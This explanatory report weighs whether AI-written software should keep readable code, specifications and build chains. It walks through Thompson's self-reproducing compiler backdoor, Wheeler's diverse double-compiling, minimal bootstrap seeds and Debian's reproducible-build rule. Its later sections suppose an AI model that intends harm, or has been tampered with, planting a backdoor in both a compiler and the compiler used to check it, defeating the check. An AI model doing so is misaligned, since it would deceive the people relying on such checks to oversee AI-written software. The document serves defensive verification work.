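# Requiring readable code, specifications and build chains for software written by AI

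## What a readable layer is, and the case for dropping it

A readable layer is any form of a program, between the request for it and the running machine code, that a trained person can read. Examples are a specification, which sets down what the program must do, and source code in a language such as C or Python, which a tool translates into machine code. For some seventy years people wrote these layers because they had no other practical way to build large programs. AI has weakened that reason. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that AI generates most of the code merged into its systems, according to Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026). Some computer scientists and executives now expect AI to eliminate readable layers. Others want to keep them, by rule if necessary, so that people can inspect what a machine has built.

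### One small program, form by form

Suppose a public library asks for a program that charges twenty cents a day for late books, but never more than five dollars. Anyone can understand that request, and it keeps the purpose in the words of the person who wants the program. But it doesn't cover books returned early, so a programmer who took it literally could write a program that calculates a negative fine and pays the borrower.

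A specification is a statement of what a program must do, in prose or formal logic, and it closes such gaps. If d is the number of days late, the fee in cents is 0 when d ≤ 0, and otherwise the smaller of 20d and 500. Every whole number of days now has exactly one correct fee. However, the specification omits how to calculate the fee and why it is capped.

Source code, the program text in a programming language, supplies the method:

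```
/* Nobody should owe more than the price of a paperback. */
int late_fee(int days_late) {
    if (days_late <= 0) return 0;
    int fee = days_late * 20;
    return fee > 500 ? 500 : fee;
}
```

The comment on the first line preserves the reason for the cap, if the programmer writes it. The code also has a size limit that the specification lacks. Most machines store a C `int` in 32 bits, so beyond 107,374,182 days the multiplication overflows and the result is undefined in C. That is about 294,000 years, too long to matter for a library book, but the same kind of bug matters much more when the number represents money or memory. Formal verification can rule out such bugs with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets its formal specification. The proof still depends on a trusted base, the parts that people must assume are correct for the guarantee to hold. These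 usually include the proof checker and the processor.

A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary, the file of machine code that a processor runs. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026), an essay in reply to Elon Musk, describes the stages. The compiler splits the text into words and symbols, arranges them in a tree that shows the program's grammar, and checks that the program makes sense. If the library's programmer misspells `days_late` on the third line, the compiler stops there and reports an error with the line number. Otherwise it rewrites the tree in an intermediate form that isn't tied to any particular language or processor, reworks that form to make the program faster, and picks the machine instructions.

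The fine calculator compiles to a few dozen bytes, which contain only what the processor needs. The comment and the names are gone. The number 20 is usually missing too, so a librarian could not check the daily rate by searching for it. Compilers for ordinary PC processors tend to replace that multiplication with two faster steps (multiplying by five, then shifting to multiply by four). The bytes also run on only one family of processors, whereas the C text will compile for nearly any. A decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from a binary, could work out that something is multiplied by 20 and capped at 500, but it could not recover the reference to the paperback.

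Real programs also need readable instructions for the build chain, which is all the tools, scripts and inputs that turn source code into the binary people install. Two people who compile the same source code with different compiler settings can easily get different binaries.

People built these layers for their own convenience. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote machine code by hand and copied memory addresses from a paper library. Grace Hopper's A-0 compiler of 1952 cut a month of such work to five minutes, according to the same essay. As teams grew, programmers also began using source code to communicate with each other. Modular, which develops the programming language Mojo, argued in 2023 that a language also lets one person tell another what a program should do, since people write most code once and read it many times. If AI writes the code, people still have to check it, repair it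 and move it between machines. The case for dropping the readable layers is that AI can take over those jobs too.

### Shavit's argument

Nir Shavit, who teaches computer science at MIT, argues for dropping the readable layer in an essay, MIT CSAIL (2026), *Farewell to human readable code*. Shavit grants that today's AI writes tidy code with sensible names, because it learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating human play, but after training on millions of games against themselves, they produced moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that as training rewards models for results rather than for resembling human code, they will likewise find constructs that "work well and read terribly".

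Programs would then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects". People could test their behaviour, as they test physical objects, but looking inside would take great effort and might not be useful. AI tools would establish that the software is correct, fast and safe, and people would trust those tools roughly as a manager trusts a capable employee without reading every line they write. Comments and clear structure would lose their point, because the AI that wrote a program would always be available to explain or change it.

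Some evidence already supports Shavit's forecast. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) relays an account by Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who watched OpenAI engineers scroll through one of their own kernels, a program that does heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. Nanos was convinced that they knew the hardware and the concepts well but had no idea what this code did. The AI had written and tested it, and it ran correctly and fast. This is one visitor's impression of one program, but Shavit's forecast should come true first for kernels, because speed is easy to measure and the reward for it is large.

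The chess comparison is weaker on the question of trust. Chess has fixed rules and a final score, so nobody needs to understand a move to know that it won, whereas the only comparable score for software comes from the tests that somebody thought to run. A laptop can try the fine calculator on all 4.3 billion of its possible inputs in under a minute. But a function with two 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, which would take some 10²² years to test at a billion a second. Testers therefore try only a sample, which works tolerably well for finding honest mistakes that affect many inputs. Sampling works badly against a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone unauthorised access or control, because its maker can tie it to a single input that no tester will hit by chance. Physicists don't face this problem, because nobody has designed what they study to pass their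 tests. Shavit's answer is that AI tools will do the checking, but people would then need a reason to trust those tools.

### Musk's prediction, and how it stands

Musk went further at a staff meeting of the AI company xAI in February 2026. Babu and Hu reported for Reuters that he said "maybe even by the end of this year" nobody would bother with coding: "The AI just creates the binary directly." According to a fuller account by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, published when the clip circulated again in June, Musk also expected AI to make a "much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler", and called traditional coding an intermediate step that people would probably not need by the end of the year.

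With less than four weeks of 2026 left, this has not happened. By August, Musk was already describing it as still to come. Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026) reported his claim that source code was about to become like assembly language (the human-readable form of machine code, which few programmers still write) and that the next step would be to get rid of it. His own company still works in source code. In July it published the entire codebase of its coding tool, Grok Build (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). In September it released Grok 4.7, which *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (Franzen, 2026) describes as its latest model for coding and professional work.

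Inability is no longer a good explanation for this. The February reply to Musk included the claim that a language model cannot produce a correct binary at all, which now looks wrong. llmtobinary's *an AI writes the machine code* is a working demonstration of an AI writing programs byte by byte, without source code or a compiler, although for a virtual chip designed to suit the AI rather than for the processors in people's computers.

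Cost is a stronger argument for keeping compilers. The same reply quotes Glauber Costa, founder of the database company Turso, who pointed out that compiling uses only processor time, which is cheaper than running a model. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, the fragments in which a model writes. A binary that takes a million tokens to write would therefore cost $25 at every attempt, while a compiler would produce it for a fraction of a cent. Falling model prices make AI-written source code cheaper too. Costa added that an AI that became better at compiling than today's compilers would write a compiler and use that.

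Models already sometimes make themselves a readable layer when the target language is hard to read. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled the task of adding signed decimal numbers in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read language of eight symbols. GPT-5.4 wrote a generator in Python, JavaScript or Rust, depending on which the researchers supplied, rather than writing the symbols directly. It gave the memory cells names and let the generator produce the symbols.

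### What people would give up

According to the reply to Musk, without readable code programmers could no longer compare two versions line by line, colleagues could not review a change before release, a crash would give a memory address instead of a line number, and security auditors could not read the file they were auditing. Some of these losses are overstated, because specialists do examine binaries, though slowly, and AI can help them. The loss of portability is harder to remedy, because an AI that writes binaries must produce and test a separate one for each kind of processor.

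Source code also lets other programs find mistakes automatically, which helps AI as much as it helps people. *From LLMS to Agents in Programming* (2026) tested models on 699 tasks in C, with and without access to a compiler. The error messages raised the share of programs that compiled by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, according to a summary, *What happens if you give a compiler to an LLM…*. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 probably gain less. There is weaker evidence from chip design, where *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) found that the choice of intermediate form between the request and the finished circuit affected success more than the choice of model.

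In *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, Feng, Damevski and Santos (2026) distinguish access, the ability to get software made, from control, the ability to inspect, evaluate, maintain and govern it. AI widens access, but they argue that control may shrink to the few who own or understand the infrastructure. People remain responsible for the software even if they lose control of it. Their evidence is a single panel discussion at Oregon State University, so this is informed opinion, but the point about responsibility needs little empirical support. When users found in July that xAI's coding tool could upload whole directories of their files, including passwords, they wanted an explanation from xAI, and the company released the source code within about a day.

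Those who would drop source code reasonably point out that hardly anyone reads assembly language now, and nobody misses it. Feng and colleagues describe a long series of steps, starting with FORTRAN in the 1950s, that each moved programmers further from the machine. But programmers could stop reading assembly because a compiler starts from a text with a defined meaning and returns the same result given the same text, version and settings. A request in English has no defined meaning, so the comparison holds only if something equally exact replaces source code as the top layer.

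A specification might serve as the readable layer if people stop reading source code. In *Djinnlang* (2026), the specification is the only text that a person writes or reviews, and AI produces both the code and a proof that the code meets it. In one case, this cost $236 for 81 lines.

### What a rule could cover

"Require readable code" can mean at least four different rules. The broadest would cover all AI-written software, even a script used once to rename photos. No authority could check compliance on that scale. The rule would also be easy to follow today, because models still write readable code by default, but if Shavit is right, it would become hard to follow just when it began to matter.

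A rule is much easier to introduce for safety-critical software, whose failure can kill people, because regulators already approve such software before use. In aviation, they also expect traceability, which means documented links in both directions between each requirement and the source code and machine code that fulfil it.

Governments could also use their position as customers. A ministry buying a benefits system can require the source code, specification and build instructions in the contract without waiting for a new law, though the requirement would apply only to software the ministry buys.

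The remaining version covers the AI developers' own systems, the programs that train, run and monitor their models. OpenAI's kernel is one example. The argument for a rule is unusually direct because AI increasingly writes the software people use to supervise AI, and a flaw in that software could hide flaws elsewhere. But outsiders seldom see any of this code, and the developers are racing one another.

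### What a layer must do to be of use

Under any of these rules, a readable layer helps with oversight only if people can understand it, it matches the binary that runs, and somebody reads it. A layer can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

Knowing the language a program is written in is not enough to understand it. Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026), in *Towards Actionable Visualization*, call the readability of AI-written code a side effect of training that can vary from one fragment to the next. Readable code can also mislead. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, examined an AI-written compiler of about 100,000 lines and found code presented as performing an optimisation that did nothing in basic tests. Published code may also reveal little about the system it belongs to. Researchers told the technology site Engadget that the code X released for its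 "for you" feed did little to show how the network works in 2026 (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

Reviewers also need a way to check that the published source matches the running software. In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code and, more unusually, to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it is the code actually running, Rudra reported. The strongest general method is a reproducible build, which gives the same binary, bit for bit, whenever anyone builds the same source in the same specified environment. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare the binaries. The build tools themselves could still be compromised. A trusting-trust attack is a backdoor that exists only in a build tool's binary and copies itself into later versions built from clean source, so reading the source can't reveal it. Every build chain has to start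 from some ready-made binaries, called its bootstrap seed, and a smaller seed leaves fewer places to hide such a backdoor.

Reading is the hardest test to enforce by rule. A law can require a company to keep source code, but someone still has to read it, and AI produces code faster than people can review it. Speakers on the Oregon panel said that open-source maintainers receive large volumes of AI-assisted contributions, many of which may look plausible but still need human attention. Feng and colleagues suggest research into tools that show reviewers how the specification has changed, so that they read a few altered requirements instead of several thousand altered lines of code.

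## Thompson's compiler: clean source code, compromised program

The idea of requiring source code for inspection and the main objection to it are both more than fifty years old. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated the security of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer, for the US Air Force. According to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023), their evaluation suggested requiring source code so that buyers could inspect a system on delivery, but also described how an intruder could defeat the inspection. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a backdoor in the compiler's binary could reinsert itself whenever somebody recompiled the compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) quotes Karger and Schell's view that such backdoors were "quite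 practical to implement".

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, took the idea from that evaluation and built such a compiler. He explained it in his Turing Award lecture, given in October 1983 and published in 1984 as "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people who use untrusted code. A requirement for readable source code would therefore not expose such a backdoor, even if a company handed over every line and reviewers read it all without a mistake.

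### How a binary can hold what its source code lacks

Thompson starts with a harmless example. In C, programmers write the two characters `\n` for a line break, which the computer stores as the number 10. For the compiler to make this conversion, somebody must first write the 10 into its source code. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 10 with `\n`, because the resulting binary already converts `\n` to 10. From then on, the source code defines `\n` as `\n`, and the 10 passes from each compiler binary to the next without appearing in the source code.

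A backdoor can spread in the same way. Thompson's altered C compiler did two extra things. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password. When it compiled the C compiler, it added both alterations to the new binary. Thompson could then restore the clean source code and the alterations would persist. Someone who read all of the login program and the compiler would not find the backdoor, because the source code no longer contained it. Recompiling everything would not help either, since the only compiler available was the altered one. According to Wheeler, Thompson also altered the tool that displays machine code in readable form, so that it hid the additions.

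Thompson's alterations were small, at 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, in files dated June 1975. At a conference in March 2023, he said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, one of the developers of the Go programming language, then asked him for it.

Thompson let one other group at Bell Labs, his employer, pick up the altered compiler, and accounts of what happened next differ. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox, who compared many retellings, concludes that the group noticed something odd because a bug made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself, and that they ended up with a clean copy. Thompson himself says they broke the mechanism without finding out what it was. If Cox is right, the group was alerted by the bug and not by reading source code.

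Several obvious remedies fail. People could compare the compiler's binary with its source code by hand, but compilers are too large and change too quickly. A program could make the comparison, but compilers rearrange code so heavily that the program would be about as complex as a compiler, and people would have to trust it too. Users could accept only source code and compile it themselves, but this doesn't help if their own compiler is altered. Many developers, including those of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, also have a new compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that the last two results match. An altered compiler passes this test because it inserts the same alteration into each new copy.

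Cox doubts that attackers need anything as elaborate as Thompson's attack, since hardly anyone checks whether the binaries they install match the published source code, and programmers routinely download and run code written by strangers. This is a fair point about most attackers, but some have targeted compilers. Wheeler cites Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, which modified installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected whatever they compiled. The easier attacks also leave evidence that can be found by reading the source code, or by recompiling it and comparing the result with the binary. Wheeler argues that a government willing to work for decades might well want an attack that leaves no such evidence.

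### Compiling twice

Thompson's attack works only if every new compiler descends from the altered one. In 1998 Henry Spencer posted a few sentences online about using a second, unrelated compiler to break that line of descent. Wheeler developed them into a method called diverse double-compiling, tested it and proved the conditions under which it works.

Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from source code s. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler and s the source code that supposedly produced it. T is the binary of a second compiler that can handle s. If A supposedly compiled itself, as is common, the steps are:

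1. Check that A can reproduce itself, so that c(s, A) = A.
2. Compile s with the second compiler, giving B₁ = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again with the result, giving B₂ = c(s, B₁) = c(s, c(s, T)).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

The first step cannot reveal a backdoor. Wheeler recommends it as a control because it shows whether the testers have recorded the build settings well enough for the later steps to give meaningful results.

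B₁ will almost certainly differ from A, since two compilers rarely generate the same instructions. But both are translations of s, so if both translations are faithful, they must produce the same output from the same input. Here the input is s, which A compiles into A and B₁ compiles into B₂.

Suppose the suspect compiler, A, multiplies by 20 in the two faster steps used for the library's fine calculator (times five, then shift), and that its own source code contains one multiplication by 20. T, a plainer compiler, uses the ordinary multiply instruction. If A has been tampered with, it also contains a block of code, X, which it inserts into every copy of the compiler that it compiles.

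| Binary | If A is clean | If A contains X |
|---|---|---|
| A | times five, shift | times five, shift, X |
| c(s, A) | times five, shift | times five, shift, X |
| B₁ = c(s, T) | ordinary multiply | ordinary multiply |
| B₂ = c(s, B₁) | times five, shift | times five, shift |
| Is B₂ the same as A? | Yes | No |

A reproduces itself in both columns, so the control step passes either way. B₁ contains the ordinary multiply instruction because T produced it. But B₁ follows the rules in s, so the compiler it produces, B₂, has the two faster steps. A had no part in making B₁, so X never gets into it. If T contained X too, B₁ and B₂ would both contain it, and B₂ would match the tampered A exactly.

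Testers therefore don't need to know in advance which compiler to trust. As Cox points out, a match means that either both compilers are clean or both carry the same backdoor, and a shared backdoor is much less likely if unconnected people made the compilers. Repeating the test with a third and a fourth compiler makes it even less likely.

When a different compiler, the parent, produced A, testers compile the parent's source code, s_P, in the first round. Then B₂ = c(s, c(s_P, T)), and reviewers have to read both s and s_P.

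Using T to check A is safer than using T for everything, because an attacker has to corrupt both compilers instead of T alone. T may also be slow or lack features that people need.

Earlier writers had also suggested using a second compiler, but they missed that the final result could be identical to the original. This makes the method practical, because any computer can quickly check whether two files are identical, while no procedure can decide in general whether two different binaries always behave the same way. Outsiders can also run the check after a compiler's release, without asking its developers to change how they distribute it.

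### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's main proof assumes that T translates the source code s accurately, so B₁ behaves as s specifies. Because s specifies a compiler that can accurately translate s, B₁ can do that. Whatever an accurate compiler produces from s corresponds to s, meaning that the binary does exactly what the source code specifies and nothing else. B₂ therefore corresponds to s, and if A is identical to B₂, then A does too. A program called prover9 found the 19-line formal version, and a separate program checked it.

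The argument requires T to translate s correctly, but it does not assume that A is free of backdoors. T may have many other bugs, or even backdoors aimed at other programs, and it needs to support only the parts of the language that s uses. A simple compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness would be a good choice for T, even if it is too slow for daily work.

A second proof shows that B₂ and A must match if nobody has tampered with anything and the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. The method depends on reproducible builds to meet the second condition. A mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one. The compiler may contain a backdoor, or it may have written the time of day into its output.

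The assumptions also don't require s to be benign. If somebody wrote a backdoor openly into the source code, it would pass through both compilations and the results would still match exactly. Somebody still has to read the source code, but diverse double-compiling makes that worth the effort, because the reader then knows that the text describes the binary.

### Four compilers

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. The first was TinyCC, a small C compiler that Fabrice Bellard originally wrote for a contest in unreadable code. With GCC as T, the binaries didn't match. After much work, Wheeler traced the difference to two accidental faults. A bug made TinyCC generate longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself, and TinyCC also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without ever setting the last two. Once both faults were patched, the binaries were identical.

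The next two were a pair of very small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and the other deliberately corrupted. Both compiled a factorial program correctly, and each could reproduce itself from the correct source code. They differed only when given a login program. Double-compiling the correct source code produced a binary that matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one, and comparing it with the corrupted one revealed the code that checked for the login program. This was the only test with a real backdoor to find, and Wheeler knew beforehand that it was there.

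Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method worked at scale. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to reproduce the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but failed because Fedora had not kept enough information about how it had built the binary. So Wheeler compiled a fresh GCC to serve as the suspect, and used Intel's compiler as T. Intel could not legally have copied GCC's code into its proprietary product, so an attacker would have had to write two separate backdoors and get them into two organisations.

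Again, the first attempt failed. The build wrote the full name of its working folder into the binary, so both builds had to use a folder of the same name. GCC's build scripts also didn't recompile one library in the second round, contrary to their documentation, so the finished product contained code generated by two different compilers. After Wheeler corrected this, the results matched bit for bit.

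That is good evidence, with some reservations, that the method can handle an industrial compiler. Wheeler had to use GCC 3.0.4, an old version, because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile the newer ones he tried. The test covered GCC's C compiler but not the assembler, the linker (which joins pieces of machine code into one program) or the standard C library. Most of the effort went into finding out how the build actually worked. Developers could make later tests easier by keeping exact build records.

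### Starting from 357 bytes

A second compiler also has to be built with other software, which could itself be compromised. The other defense against Thompson's attack is to trace the build chain back to a bootstrap seed small enough for a person to read.

Guix is a Linux distribution, an operating system assembled from thousands of separately developed programs. Its builds used to start, like those of other distributions, from ready-made copies of a compiler, a C library, a command shell and various utilities. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of the Guix manual, gives their combined size as about 250 MB and calls auditing them "next to impossible". Reading them nonstop at one byte a second would take almost eight years.

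The project cut this down in stages. By 2020 only two small sets of compiler tools were left, plus a program to direct the build. In 2023 the project replaced the two sets with hex0, a program of 357 bytes that takes six minutes to read at the same rate. Guix's announcement, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), describes how the rest of the system is built from it. Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments, and writes one byte for every two digits. Its own source code is such a file, in which one line contains the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments. Anyone with a list of the processor's instructions can check the file by hand, and because the digits correspond exactly to the bytes, Guix counts the binary itself as source code.

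Each tool then builds a slightly more convenient one:

- hex1 and hex2 let programmers label places in a program instead of counting bytes.
- M0 lets them write names for instructions instead of digits.
- cc_x86 compiles a small part of the C language, and M2-Planet compiles more of it.
- M2-Planet compiles Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme, from about 5,000 lines of simple C.
- Mes runs a C compiler written in Scheme, which compiles TinyCC, the same compiler that Wheeler tested first.
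- TinyCC leads to GCC 2.95.3, a version from 2001, and from there to later versions of GCC.

With GCC, Guix can build the rest of its collection, which in 2023 formed a network of more than 22,000 packages.

The build has to pass through a long series of old programs because modern tools can't be built without other modern tools. Since 2013, compiling GCC has required a compiler for C++, a much larger language than C. Since 2018, building the GNU C library has required Python. The Guix developers ask the maintainers of such programs to consider how someone could build them from scratch, and a rule on build chains could require the same.

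The 357-byte figure describes only where the chain of compilers begins. In 2023 Guix still used a ready-made binary of about 25 MiB, the Scheme interpreter Guile, to direct the building of the first packages. This opaque binary was roughly 73,000 times the size of the seed, and because it ran all the build steps, it could have interfered with any of them. Counting it, the part people couldn't realistically read had shrunk by only about nine tenths.

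NixOS, the distribution whose design Guix adapted, has followed. In *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Dortmund, Jansen (2025) built a working NixOS from a seed that people can check by hand. Three complete runs on a virtual machine with 12 processor cores took between 17 hours 3 minutes and 17 hours 43 minutes. Some of the source files had vanished from the web or changed since publication, and the build finished without manual help only after Jansen had collected all of them in advance. The system still needed a ready-made binary of the Rust compiler.

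Separately, NixOS developers have since added a bootstrap of this kind to their official package collection. A participant in the forum thread about Jansen's thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, says the official bootstrap covers 32-bit and 64-bit PC processors, with experimental work under way for two other families. The developers' chat log, *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), shows them celebrating the change on 28 January 2026 and confirming that the old bundles of ready-made tools were gone on those processors. The basic C tools now have a readable origin there, but compilers for languages such as Rust start from binaries of their own.

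*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that build tools other than compilers can carry such an attack. Wheeler's method can cover these tools if testers treat the whole set of build tools as "the compiler" and repeat the build with a different set, but they then have much more source code to read. A small seed helps more directly, whichever tool the attacker compromises.

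### What people still have to trust

The NixOS developers list four things that still don't come from source code: the hardware with its built-in firmware, a running Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), a program that carries out Nix's build instructions, and the seed. People can read the seed, but the other three are much larger and run during the build.

Jansen's longer chain compiles its own Linux kernel partway through and switches to it, which leaves one less thing to trust. But another computer with an ordinary operating system has to prepare the files before the build starts. Jansen considers malicious firmware the more realistic danger, since software can't prevent it. Thompson had warned that defects become harder to detect at lower levels. Wheeler notes that firmware is also software, so the same checks could apply to it. That works only if the manufacturer supplies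 the source code, and the chip that runs the firmware is still harder to compare than a file.

Diverse double-compiling adds the comparison tool to the trusted base. If somebody altered that tool to report a match every time, the test would prove nothing. A compromised program for copying the two files into place could also defeat the test. Copying and comparing files are simple tasks, though, and people can repeat them with unrelated tools on unrelated machines. Wheeler advises running the whole test on an isolated computer that does nothing else. Few users would do this, so he suggests that government agencies or other trusted bodies test the important compilers and publish digital fingerprints of the binaries that pass. Anyone could then check a download against the published fingerprints.

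### When an AI writes the compiler

All of this still applies when an AI writes a compiler's source code, because the proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. Jones examined an AI-written C compiler of about 100,000 lines, which testers could check in the same way as GCC. A match would show that the binary contains what the source code specifies, including anything harmful the AI put in the source.

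AI could also make the check take much less work. One of Wheeler's practical obstacles was that a language may have only one compiler, or that the compiler's source code may use extensions no other compiler supports. His remedy was to write a second compiler, which in 2009 was a lot of work for a single test. But T can be slow and crude, and it has to compile only one program. Current models do well at narrow, well-defined tasks like writing such a compiler. For example, a plain Rust compiler that could compile only the official Rust compiler's source code would be useful for this check.

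It is difficult to ensure that two compilers are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which separate programmers wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Two compilers written by the same AI model probably have even more in common. Wheeler responded to Knight and Leveson that shared mistakes matter little here, because a self-reproducing backdoor takes deliberate and clever programming, and two compilers will not acquire the same one by accident. His argument also holds for compilers written by AI, but only for backdoors that arise by accident.

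Wheeler argued that Intel's compiler could be trusted as a check because an attacker would have to get into two organisations to corrupt both compilers. That protection is lost if one AI model writes both the compiler being checked (A) and the compiler used to check it (T), since a model that intends harm, or that someone has tampered with, could corrupt both. Using models from different developers would restore some of the protection, though less than it might seem if they learned from much the same code. Reviewers can also read T's source code, which should be far shorter than that of a production compiler.

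Testers must compile the new T before they can run it, and if they use A, a backdoor in A could pass into T and spoil the test. They could instead compile T with a compiler built up from the 357 bytes of the Guix chain. They could also use an old compiler, since Wheeler observed that one written long before A is unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed at A, provided that testers have a copy nobody could have altered since. A compiler on a disc from 2005 predates both AI-written compilers and the models that write them, which makes archives of old software more valuable than they were.

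None of this works if an AI writes the binary directly, as Musk predicted, because there is no source code to compile. Letting a model do the compiler's job would be little better. Its output may vary from one run to the next, so testers could conclude nothing from a mismatch, and the model would become part of the trusted base. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which is 560 times the size of the seed that Guix replaced because nobody could audit it.

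## Debian's rule that packages must rebuild bit for bit

Reproducible builds, on which Wheeler's method depends, can also expose a simpler attack than Thompson's. In this attack, an intruder leaves the published source code unchanged and adds malicious code while the developer's machines are building the program. Attackers did this to the software company SolarWinds, whose customers then installed the altered updates. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites that attack as a reason to let outsiders rebuild software and compare the results.

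Since 9 May 2026, Debian has used bit-for-bit rebuilds to decide which software it accepts. Debian is a Linux distribution that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages, each containing a program's files and the instructions for installing them. Anyone can read the source code, but nearly all users install ready-made binaries.

### Why two builds differ

Suppose the programmer of the library's fine calculator adds a line that displays the build date, using `__DATE__`, which the C compiler replaces with the current date. Compiling the same source code on Monday and again on Tuesday then produces different binaries, although both calculate every fine correctly. Rebuilders usually compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a whole file. Changing one character of the date changes the hash completely, just as a backdoor would, so rebuilders can't tell from the hash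 which of the two happened.

Most causes are as dull as this one, and developers know how to remove them:

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into the program, its manual or a compressed file | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source code |
| File order | The disk lists files in no particular order, and the build packs them in that order | Sort the names first |
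| Paths | The compiler writes down the full name of its working folder | Write only the part of the name inside the project, or always use the same folder |
| Parallelism | Tasks that run side by side finish in a different order each time | Put the results in a fixed order before joining them |
| Random values | A tool makes up a new identifier for every build | Calculate the identifier from the contents |
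| Machine details | The build notes the number of processor cores or the version of the kernel | Leave them out |

The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across distributions, defined a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to keep timestamps the same across builds. Tools that support it use the date it holds instead of the computer's clock. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) counted 422 kinds of problem that the project had documented by November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30% of them, randomness for 17% and paths for 16%.

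Some sources of variation between builds are useful. Many digital signatures need a fresh random number, and in May Wheeler warned on the project's mailing list that naive ways of making signatures repeatable may reveal the private key. Developers can also make GCC faster by measuring a trial run and using the measurements to recompile it, but the measurements can vary, so the resulting builds may differ. According to the Reproducible Builds project's report for May 2026, its testers had been building GCC without this step, and they restored it to avoid "a false sense of reproducibility".

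### How a rebuilder checks a package

When one of Debian's machines builds a package, it also writes a small text file, called a .buildinfo file, that describes the build. An independent rebuilder uses it as follows:

1. Read the .buildinfo file to find the exact version of the source code, the compiler and every other package that the build used.
2. Download those versions. Many will be out of date by then, so Debian keeps an archive of every package since 2005.
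3. Install them on a clean system and build the package with the same settings.
4. Calculate the hash of the result and compare it with the hash of the package that Debian distributes.
5. Publish the outcome, with a digital signature if the hashes match.

If the two packages don't match, a program called diffoscope unpacks them, and any packages inside them, until it can show the difference in readable form. For the fine calculator, it would show two dates side by side.

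Debian also has an older test, which builds each package twice in deliberately different conditions and compares the results. This test is harder to pass, but it can't detect a compromised build machine, because users download neither of the two builds it compares. Holger Levsen, a Debian developer, made this point in a talk in Hamburg in May. Packages would still pass the older test even if an intruder had altered every copy on Debian's servers. The new rule therefore relies on reproduce.debian.net, a service that rebuilds the packages Debian actually distributes.

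### What the rule blocks

A new or updated package first enters a section of Debian called unstable, then moves to testing if it passes various checks. Testing eventually becomes the next stable release. Debian's *bits from the release team*, sent on 10 May, announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The software that moves packages into testing now blocks any new package that rebuilders can't reproduce. It also blocks an update to a package already in testing if the package rebuilt identically before the update but no longer does.

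The rule is less strict than headlines about mandatory reproducible builds suggested. A package already in testing that had never rebuilt identically can stay there. Maintainers can also ask for an exception by filing a bug report that explains why they can't fix the problem. Gevers (2026), who wrote the release team's announcement, said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions but that their number would hopefully fall. The rule doesn't affect the current stable release. It will first apply to Debian 14, which should appear in mid-2027.

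Rudra (2026), in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, reported that 98.29% of packages already passed, with 23,731 reproduced and 414 not. This counts only packages that work on every kind of processor, which mostly contain scripts, documentation, fonts and other data instead of machine code. The packages it leaves out matter most for checking whether machine code matches its source code. Borisov, in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, gave almost the same count, 23,728, but described it as covering all architectures, probably because Debian's label for processor-independent packages is "all".

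The older, harsher test does include them. In late June 2026, the Reproducible Builds project's overview of Debian 14 showed that 95.4% of source packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs passed. Another 3.3% gave two different results, and most of the rest didn't build at all. The project's earlier statistics put the share that passed at 96.3% in October 2025, and the number of packages with differing results had risen from 761 to 1,256 by June. The decline doesn't mean that the rule failed, since the rule relies on the other test and had been in force for only seven weeks by then.

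### Measurements on Arch Linux and NixOS

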